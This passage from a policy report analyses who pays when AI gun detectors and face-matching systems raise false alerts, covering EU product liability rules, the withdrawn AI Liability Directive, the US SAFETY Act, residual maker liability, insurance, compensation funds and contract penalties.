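| Jonas's detention, fright and humiliation | Not by themselves |
| Loss of privacy, or discrimination | Not by themselves |
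| Wages lost because of a stop that injured nobody | No |

People can claim compensation under the directive only for death, injury, damaged property and lost or corrupted data, and for losses that follow from them. The directive has no minimum for property damage, while the 1985 rules excluded damage below €500. Psychological harm counts only if it affects a person's general state of health and is serious enough that it could require treatment.

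Jonas therefore cannot recover damages from the maker under these rules, even if Lena proves that the software was defective. He could if he later developed an anxiety disorder that a doctor diagnosed. The diagnosis requirement means courts don't have to set damages for every moment of fright, but it excludes the most common harm from a false alert, the stop itself.

### Causation and defences

Lena must also show that the defect caused her injuries. Courts presume this if the product is defective and the harm is of a kind that such a defect typically causes. Under the preamble, courts judge what is typical mainly from similar cases, and Europe has few involving gun detectors.

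The maker will probably blame the teacher who called the police or the officers who used force. Under Article 13, a third party's conduct does not reduce the maker's liability if a defect also caused the damage. This makes it much less useful for makers to argue that a human reviewer stood between the software and the arrest. But Lena must first establish that the defect was a cause. If the school had cancelled the alert and the teacher had ignored a clear message, the maker could argue that the software's error no longer mattered. Carrying an umbrella is not negligent, but any negligence by Lena could also reduce the award.

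The maker or another company in the supply chain can escape liability by proving one of these defences:

- It did not put the product on the market or into service or, if it is a distributor, did not supply it.
- The defect probably arose after the product went on sale.
- The defect resulted from complying with legal requirements.
- Scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect.
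- It made only a component, and the defect came from the larger product's design or its manufacturer's instructions.
- It only modified the product, and the defect was in a part that the modification did not affect.

The second defence is far weaker for software. A maker that can still supply updates remains in control of the product, so it is liable if an update introduces the defect or if the product is defective because it lacks an update needed for safety. The directive does not itself require makers to supply updates, and a maker is not responsible if the school fails to install one.

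Countries differ on whether a company can escape liability by showing that a defect was undiscoverable. The law firm Covington (2025) reports that Finland's draft omits this defence, while Germany's keeps it. The defence would probably not help Lena's opponent, because the test is the most advanced knowledge available, not what the company knew, and the industry already knows that its software confuses harmless objects with guns.

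Neither a contract nor national law may limit what the maker owes Lena. But this rule protects only the injured person. The school's contract could probably still require the school to reimburse the maker, and taxpayers would then bear the loss.

A claimant has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The right to sue normally expires ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear.

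### What Jonas can seek from the school and the police

The directive leaves other claims intact. The school and the police are public bodies, so Jonas would have to sue them under German state liability law, which generally requires a culpable breach of an official duty. A teacher who called the police after seeing a cancellation might have committed such a breach, but an officer who reasonably believed a report of a rifle probably did not.

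The European Convention on Human Rights also gives people a right to compensation for unlawful detention. Police can lawfully detain someone on reasonable suspicion that turns out to be wrong, so Jonas would need to show that the report did not justify suspecting him, or that officers held him after they no longer had reasonable suspicion. Lena has another option, because Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 2017 that a man could claim for pain and suffering after police mistook him for a suspect and injured him in a lawful operation.

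Data protection law allows compensation for distress without a medical diagnosis. In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the Court of Justice held that the distress need not reach any level of seriousness, but the claimant must prove the distress and that a breach of the law caused it. A false alert is not automatically a breach. Jonas would have a better case if the school kept a record naming him as an armed suspect after it knew the alert was wrong. Similar rules cover police data. If Jonas believed that staff or officers had treated him differently because of his race, he would need to claim under equality law.

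### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people who sue over harm caused by someone's fault. It would have complemented the product rules by easing disclosure of evidence and the burden of proof in such claims, according to a recital in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), an earlier draft of the Product Liability Directive. It would also have covered any harm for which national law allows compensation, including harm like Jonas's.

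Courts could have ordered makers and operators of high-risk AI systems to disclose evidence. Under certain conditions, if a claimant showed that a defendant had breached a relevant duty of care, a court could also have presumed that this fault caused the system's output or its failure to produce one.

The Commission dropped the proposal from its work programme on 11 February 2025 because, it said, it saw "no foreseeable agreement" between the member states and the European Parliament. Bauer notes that the proposal has no successor. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, later told members of the Parliament that a directive would not have produced uniform rules across the EU.

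Technology companies and other opponents of the proposal argued that the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive were enough, and that the EU should see how they worked before adding a third law. Axel Voss, the German conservative who led the Parliament's work on the proposal, called the withdrawal a strategic mistake. He and consumer groups argued that victims would face different fault rules in each country and would struggle to prove what had happened inside a system they could not examine.

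The critics are right about the gap, especially for people who suffer no injury, but the proposal would have done little to fill it in security cases. The disclosure rule covered only high-risk systems, and a gun detector was unlikely to count as one. The presumption linked a defendant's fault to the AI system's output, so it would not have helped against a school that failed to pass on a cancellation, a mistake made after the output. The proposal's preamble also excluded harm from human decisions when the AI system had only provided information or advice. A company could have relied on that exclusion whenever a reviewer or an officer made the final decision, which is how most of these systems are supposed to work.

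## Two ways to divide the loss: the US SAFETY Act and residual liability for makers

Some false alerts will cause harm even if the maker tests its software well and a trained reviewer studies every picture. Negligence law leaves that loss with the person harmed, because nobody was careless. Strict liability, as in the EU's new rules, makes the maker pay only if the product was defective. The US SAFETY Act limits what makers of approved security products pay after a terrorist attack, so that companies will keep selling them. *Liability for robots II* (Guerra, Parisi and Pi, 2021) instead proposes making the maker pay whenever nobody else was careless, so that companies will make their products safer.

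### Why Congress passed the SAFETY Act

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US governments wanted to buy anti-terrorism products, but many contractors hesitated to supply them. American City & County's *Anti-Terrorism Contractors Get Liability Relief* explains that insurers had begun to exclude terrorism from liability policies. Federal agencies promised to cover some contractors' losses, but in January 2002 the White House budget office restricted those promises because it feared the government could not afford them. Congress passed the Support Anti-Terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies Act later that year.

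The fear behind the SAFETY Act was reasonable, because a company that sells a scanner for a few thousand dollars cannot charge enough to cover damages for thousands of deaths if the scanner misses a bomb.

The Act offers two main levels of protection, designation and the higher level, certification. For designation, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) considers whether the product works, how large the seller's potential liability is, and whether anyone would deploy the product without protection. For certification, DHS also reviews the design and decides whether the product will perform as intended and is safe to use. Designation lasts five to eight years and is renewable (Ramish, Bolinger and Dickinson, 2026, *Terrorism Liability Protections Available Under the SAFETY Act*).

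The text of the law, in the United States Code's *Support Anti-Terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies* (2023), sets these rules for claims that arise from an act of terrorism:

- The maker owes no more in total than the amount of insurance that DHS required it to carry.
- Courts cannot award punitive damages.
- A victim can recover for distress or pain only after suffering physical harm, and the maker pays only its own share of that.
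- Money the victim receives from other sources because of the attack reduces the award.

Ramish and colleagues add that victims can sue only the seller, which protects the stadium or school that used the product.

The limit on insurance can leave victims with very little. DHS cannot demand more cover than the maker can buy without unreasonably distorting the product's price. If DHS requires $50 million of cover and 1,000 people seriously injured in an attack all win their claims, they will receive an average of $50,000 each, whatever their medical bills.

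Certification adds the government contractor defence, which normally protects companies that build equipment to the government's own specifications. For a certified product, the court presumes that the defence applies even if the buyer was a private stadium. A claimant can overcome the presumption only by showing that the maker committed fraud or wilful misconduct in what it told DHS, so proving that the design was poor is not enough.

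### Which security products have this protection

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has approved thousands of products and services. Evolv's walk-through scanner first received designation in March 2022, and DHS's *Approved Technologies* lists a new approval, dated 28 September 2026, that runs until March 2032. The list calls the scanner a "walk-through metal detector", although Evolv had marketed it as a replacement for metal detectors. Evolv Technology's *Evolv eXpedite™ Achieves SAFETY Act Designation* (2026) announced designation for the company's bag scanner too.

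ZeroEyes' gun detector has full designation, according to Urgent Communications' *ZeroEyes earns key DHS designation, reducing legal liability for customers*. Databuoy's gunshot detector also has it. The approvals also cover entire security programmes. An early 2025 version of the Department of Homeland Security list included the programmes for the Caesars Superdome in New Orleans and Coors Field in Denver.

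Omnilert (2025) announced full designation for Gun Detect in March 2025, seven months before the false alert at Kenwood High School. Its chief executive said that the product "eliminates third-party liability for the lifetime of its deployment". This seriously overstates the protection, because designation only caps the maker's liability, and it expires. Customers get stronger protection, but only against claims that arise from an act of terrorism. The Kenwood alert was triggered by a bag of crisps and did not involve terrorism, so the Act protects neither Omnilert nor Baltimore County against claims by the students.

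The announcement also raises doubts about how strictly DHS applies its criteria. Omnilert said hundreds of schools, hospitals and other sites were already using Gun Detect, so it is hard to argue that nobody would deploy the product without full designation. However, DHS weighs several criteria, and an earlier, limited approval may have encouraged some sales.

### Who decides what counts as terrorism

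The Act's protections apply only if the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that an unlawful act caused harm and involved a weapon or method intended to cause mass destruction, injury or other loss. The statute does not require a political motive, so a mass shooting at a school could qualify.

MGM Resorts tried to use the Act after a gunman fired from its Las Vegas hotel into a music festival on 1 October 2017, killing 58 people that night. MGM's security contractor at the festival had SAFETY Act certification. In 2018 MGM sued hundreds of survivors and relatives, asking federal courts to declare that it was not liable to them. It sought no money. According to The Nevada Independent, MGM argued that the contractor's protection extended to it as a "downstream user", and that the Secretary was not the only one who could decide whether an attack counted as terrorism under the Act.

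Claims Journal (2018) reported that DHS disagreed about the Secretary's role and said it had made no determination about the shooting. The Act's wording supports DHS, because it defines an act of terrorism as one "that the Secretary determines" meets the requirements. No court settled the point. MTLR's *Practicing SAFETY* reports that the parties went into mediation. MGM and its insurers later agreed to pay up to $800 million.

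In the Los Angeles Times' *MGM sues Las Vegas massacre survivors* (2018), a consultant who helps companies apply for designation compared it to a get-out-of-jail-free card for something that had not happened yet. The Las Vegas case suggests that the protection is less dependable than that. A politician decides after the attack whether to make the declaration that triggers it, knowing that doing so could cost the victims most of their compensation.

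### Contract terms that limit what makers pay

Makers can also limit their liability through sales contracts, whether or not an attack involves terrorism. Software contracts commonly cap what the supplier owes the customer, often at one year's fees, and exclude indirect losses. Baltimore County's monitoring service costs $560,000 a year. If its contract had such a cap, the district could recover at most that amount from Omnilert, however much it had to pay the students.

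A cap of this kind does not bind the students, who never signed the contract. But an indemnity clause can make the operator, and so its taxpayers, reimburse the maker for whatever the students win. Some US states restrict such promises by public bodies. A large police force can also refuse to make them, but a small school district may have to accept the maker's standard terms.

Warnings and disclaimers can protect makers too. In their earlier study, Guerra and colleagues found that autopilot makers avoided liability partly by carefully wording their disclaimers and safety warnings. The makers also fought claims aggressively and rarely settled, so courts produced a series of precedents in their favour. The "lead only" warnings from facial recognition companies could similarly protect those companies from liability.

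The SAFETY Act also requires sellers and customers to waive claims against each other, so after an attack each bears its own losses and those of its employees. This prevents years of lawsuits between companies, but it means an operator cannot recover its own losses from the maker when a scanner fails.

### How residual liability would work

Guerra and colleagues would divide the loss according to who was careless:

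| | Operator careful | Operator careless |
|---|---|---|
| Victim careful | Maker pays | Operator pays |
| Victim careless | Victim bears the loss | Depends on the local negligence rule |

They call the maker's part "residual" because it covers the losses that liability for negligence does not. The maker would pay even if its product had no defect, so the rule would also cover the unforeseen situations that product liability law leaves out.

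The main reason for putting this loss on the maker is that courts can judge some precautions much better than others. A judge can find out whether a reviewer looked at an image before approving it, but would find it much harder to decide whether the maker should have spent another $2 million on training its software to recognise umbrellas. *Liability or No Liability?* (Parisi, 2023) argues that regulators also lack the information to decide this. If the maker pays for the remaining accidents, nobody else has to set its research budget, because it will spend more on research whenever that costs less than the accidents the research would prevent.

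The economists' model expresses this as:

Expected harm = *w* × *z* × *p* × *L* ÷ *r*

Here *w* is how much the operator uses the machine, *z* is how much other people are exposed to it, *p* reflects the chance of an accident given how careful they all are, *L* is the loss from one accident, and *r* is the maker's spending on research. The maker's total cost is lowest when the last dollar of research prevents one dollar of harm. With this formula, that happens when *r* equals the square root of *w* × *z* × *p* × *L*. If operators use the machine four times as much, the maker should double its research spending. The square root comes from the formula the economists chose, but it makes sense that research is worth more when more people use the product, since one improvement benefits all of them.

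### A worked example

Suppose a security system would cause expected harm of 100 if nobody took precautions. Checks by the operator cost 10 and cut the expected harm to 40% of what it would otherwise be. Research by the maker costs 15 and cuts it to 25%. If both act, the expected harm falls to 10, because 40% of 25 is 10.

| Rule | Cost of precautions | Remaining harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is liable | 0 | 100 | 100 |
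| Operator pays if negligent | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Maker always pays | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Operator pays if negligent, otherwise maker pays | 25 | 10 | 35 |
| Same rule, with maker's expected payment capped at 5 | 10 | 40 | 50 |

If only negligent operators pay, the operator will spend 10 on checks to avoid paying 100. The maker pays nothing, so it does no research, and the remaining loss of 40 falls on victims. If only the maker pays, it will do the research, but the operator has no reason to do the checks.

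The combined rule gives both the operator and the maker a reason to act. The operator checks alerts because it would otherwise have to pay for the harm. The maker then faces a bill of 40, which it can reduce to 10 by spending 15 on research. Victims receive full compensation.

The cap removes the maker's reason to do the research. The maker will pay 5 in damages whether the remaining harm is 40 or 10, so spending 15 on research would save it nothing. Without the research, victims bear 35 of the 40 in harm. To preserve the incentive, the cap would have to exceed 25, which is the 15 for research plus the 10 in damages the maker would still owe.

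The best argument for the SAFETY Act is that a liability cap can be worthwhile if the product does a lot of good and its maker would otherwise leave the market. This argument is much stronger for a rare catastrophe that no insurer will fully cover than for everyday false alerts, which are frequent enough for a maker to estimate their cost and include it in the price.

The combined rule should also make safer products cheaper than less safe ones. A maker that does the research has costs of 25, while a competitor that skips it faces damages of 40 and must charge more. A school district could then choose the safer product by comparing prices, without understanding the software. An indemnity clause would undo this, because the unsafe maker could offer a low price and leave the district to pay the damages after an accident.

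Careful operators might still use the machines too much, since they don't pay for the remaining accidents. Guerra and colleagues suggest that makers charge a per-use fee that reflects the risk. A police force that paid for every face it scanned would have a reason not to scan at stations where it expected to find nobody on its watchlist.

The example assumes that checks remain just as effective after the software improves. But better software may eliminate the easy errors and leave reviewers with the most convincing lookalikes. If the checks then removed less than 10 of the remaining 25, they would cost more than they saved.

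### Where the incentives could fail

The maker's incentive to do research depends on how much of the harm courts compensate. In the example, the research costs 15 and reduces the maker's bill by 30. If courts compensate only half of the harm, the research reduces the bill by 15 and the maker breaks even. Below half, the maker saves money by skipping the research. This is a serious problem for false alerts, because the usual harm is a frightening or humiliating stop, and many victims would not sue over one. A fixed payment for each wrongful stop would help, even if the amount were somewhat arbitrary.

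Public operators may not pay in full for their own carelessness, because immunity blocks some claims and laws such as Maryland's cap others. If a careless operator pays for only 5% of the harm it causes, skipping the checks costs it 5 and saves it 10, so it skips them. The maker pays only when the operator was careful, so it has no reason to do the research either. The total returns to 100, and nearly all of it falls on victims. For the rule to work in policing, the maker would have to pay whenever the victim could not collect from the operator.

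Courts can also misjudge the operator's care. After a false alert leads to an arrest, the reviewer who approved it may look careless even if most people would have made the same mistake. If courts find negligence every time, the operator will always pay instead of the maker. The maker will then stop its research, and the total will return to 50. Published standards for staffing, training and tests with planted errors would give courts a better basis for judging care than hindsight.

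The rule can let the maker off too easily even when a court correctly finds someone else negligent. If a court decided that careless school staff or police were the main cause of the Kenwood stop, Omnilert could pay nothing for the software's mistake. Omnilert could still be liable for the conduct of its own reviewers, but a maker that sold only software would have no reviewers to be liable for.

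Victims' behaviour matters much less here than in a road accident. A pupil must attend school and can do little to avoid being flagged by a camera, so courts should rarely reduce an award because the victim was careless. Guerra and colleagues worry that potential victims will take too many risks if someone else always pays. This concern is weak when people have no practical way to avoid being scanned, and it is unfair to make them bear the loss from a system they did not choose.

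### Blame and the nearest human

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the way blame for an automated system's failure falls on a person who had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, for example, prosecutors charged the safety driver but found no basis for criminal charges against Uber.

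The principal at Kenwood partly fits this description. The alert's design made its cancellation easy to miss, but she could have checked with the central office first. The officer in Reno had more control because he held the evidence against the match.

Residual liability could make this problem worse, since a maker can avoid paying by proving that the operator was careless. Guerra and colleagues see an advantage in this because they expect makers to build machines that record how operators use them, which would make operators more careful and give courts better evidence. Such records would be valuable, but a maker that chose what to record might log how briefly a reviewer looked at an image and leave out the 12 other alerts waiting in the queue. The law should specify what the logs contain and give victims and operators access to them.

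Courts should also find a police force negligent if it gives one reviewer more alerts than anyone could check, even if that reviewer made the final mistake. Punishing reviewers personally could distort their judgement. Someone who risks dismissal for missing a gun, but not for approving a false alert, has a strong reason to approve every alert.

### Insurance and compensation funds

Residual liability gives victims nothing if the maker has no money. Knightscope, for instance, lost about three times its revenue in 2025. Guerra and colleagues suggest treating an operator as negligent if it keeps using an obsolete robot after the maker has gone out of business. Inspectors could also withdraw dangerous robots from service. These measures might prevent future accidents, but a school that lost its supplier mid-contract could suddenly have to choose between replacing the system and accepting liability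 for it.

Compulsory insurance deals with the problem more directly. In 2017 the European Parliament proposed a special legal status for autonomous robots. Under this status, as Guerra and colleagues describe it, a robot might need to be registered and hold its own capital and perhaps insurance, so that victims would know whom to sue. Requiring the maker to carry insurance would provide most of that benefit without creating a new kind of legal person.

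Insurance preserves a maker's incentive to do research only if the premium depends on the maker's record. A maker that pays the same premium whether or not it does research is in the same position as the maker whose liability is capped. To set a fair premium, an insurer needs to know how many false alerts a product raises and how many of those lead to stops, but few operators publish these figures.

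Insurers can also withdraw coverage. Bauer reports that exclusions for generative AI entered the insurance market in January 2026, and assumes that firms' own capital covers only 15% of what their insurance did. Many weapon detectors and face matching systems are not generative AI, so these exclusions may not affect them. A similar exclusion for automated security would leave victims relying on companies that could not pay large awards.

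A compensation fund would avoid some of these difficulties. The United States has one for vaccine injuries. It is financed by a tax on each dose, and claimants do not have to prove that anyone was careless. A fund for false alerts could pay a modest fixed sum to anyone police or guards stopped by mistake, and more to those they injured or jailed.

The fund would need to charge makers and operators according to their errors, because under a flat levy a careless company would pay no more than a careful one. The fund would also have to investigate the larger claims, or it might compensate people without anyone learning why the alert was wrong.

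### How large a penalty can prove that oversight works

A school district that buys a monitoring service cannot easily tell whether the reviewers are good. The monitoring company could reassure the district by promising a large payment for every failure, since a company with poor reviewers could not afford to keep that promise. Bauer models how large the payment would have to be and whether courts would enforce it. The model covers penalties in contracts between companies and clients, not punishments for individual reviewers, and its examples are services such as auditing and radiology.

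The payment has to exceed the client's loss because the client cannot prove every failure:

Payment needed = loss ÷ chance of proving the failure

If the client can prove 85% of failures, the payment must be about 1.18 times the loss. Proof becomes harder when the person checking the work relies on the same AI model that produced it, because the check may repeat the original mistake. If this reduces the chance of proof by 40%, to 51%, the payment must be 1.96 times the loss.

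Courts may refuse to enforce such a payment. US courts generally reject agreed damages that are far above the expected or actual loss. If courts allow only compensation for the loss, a promise to pay can show that the oversight is real only if the client can prove every failure. English courts allow a larger payment if it protects a legitimate interest and is not out of all proportion to that interest.

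Bauer argues that this test can become circular. A court will enforce a large penalty if the penalty protects genuine human oversight, but companies will maintain that oversight only if they expect courts to enforce the penalty. In the model's version of English law, the outcome depends on whether companies expect courts to enforce penalties of more than about 1.77 times the loss. If they do, expectations rise until courts enforce four times the loss, but if they expect less, expectations fall until courts allow only compensation and the promises are no longer useful as evidence.

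A loss of insurance could trigger that fall. In one simulation, companies without insurance can afford to pay only 1.5 times the loss. The market recovers if this lasts one period, but if it lasts three or more, the market settles at plain compensation and stays there after the insurance returns.

The 1.77 figure is not a reliable guide to what a court would do. It ranges from about 1.6 to 2.2 under the model's other assumptions, and the multiple of four comes from a case about interest on a loan. Bauer knows of no court that has recognised human oversight as an interest that can justify a penalty. A proof checker verified part of the mathematics, but it cannot test whether the assumptions about judges are correct.

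The link between proof and payment is much stronger, and it gives operators a cheaper option than a huge penalty. Planted errors make poor reviewing easier to prove, so a smaller payment is enough. The contract can also avoid the rules on penalties by making the payment part of the price, which Bauer expects to cost little more than the drafting. For example, a school district could agree to pay a monitoring company its full monthly fee only if the company's reviewers catch at least 95% of the planted errors.
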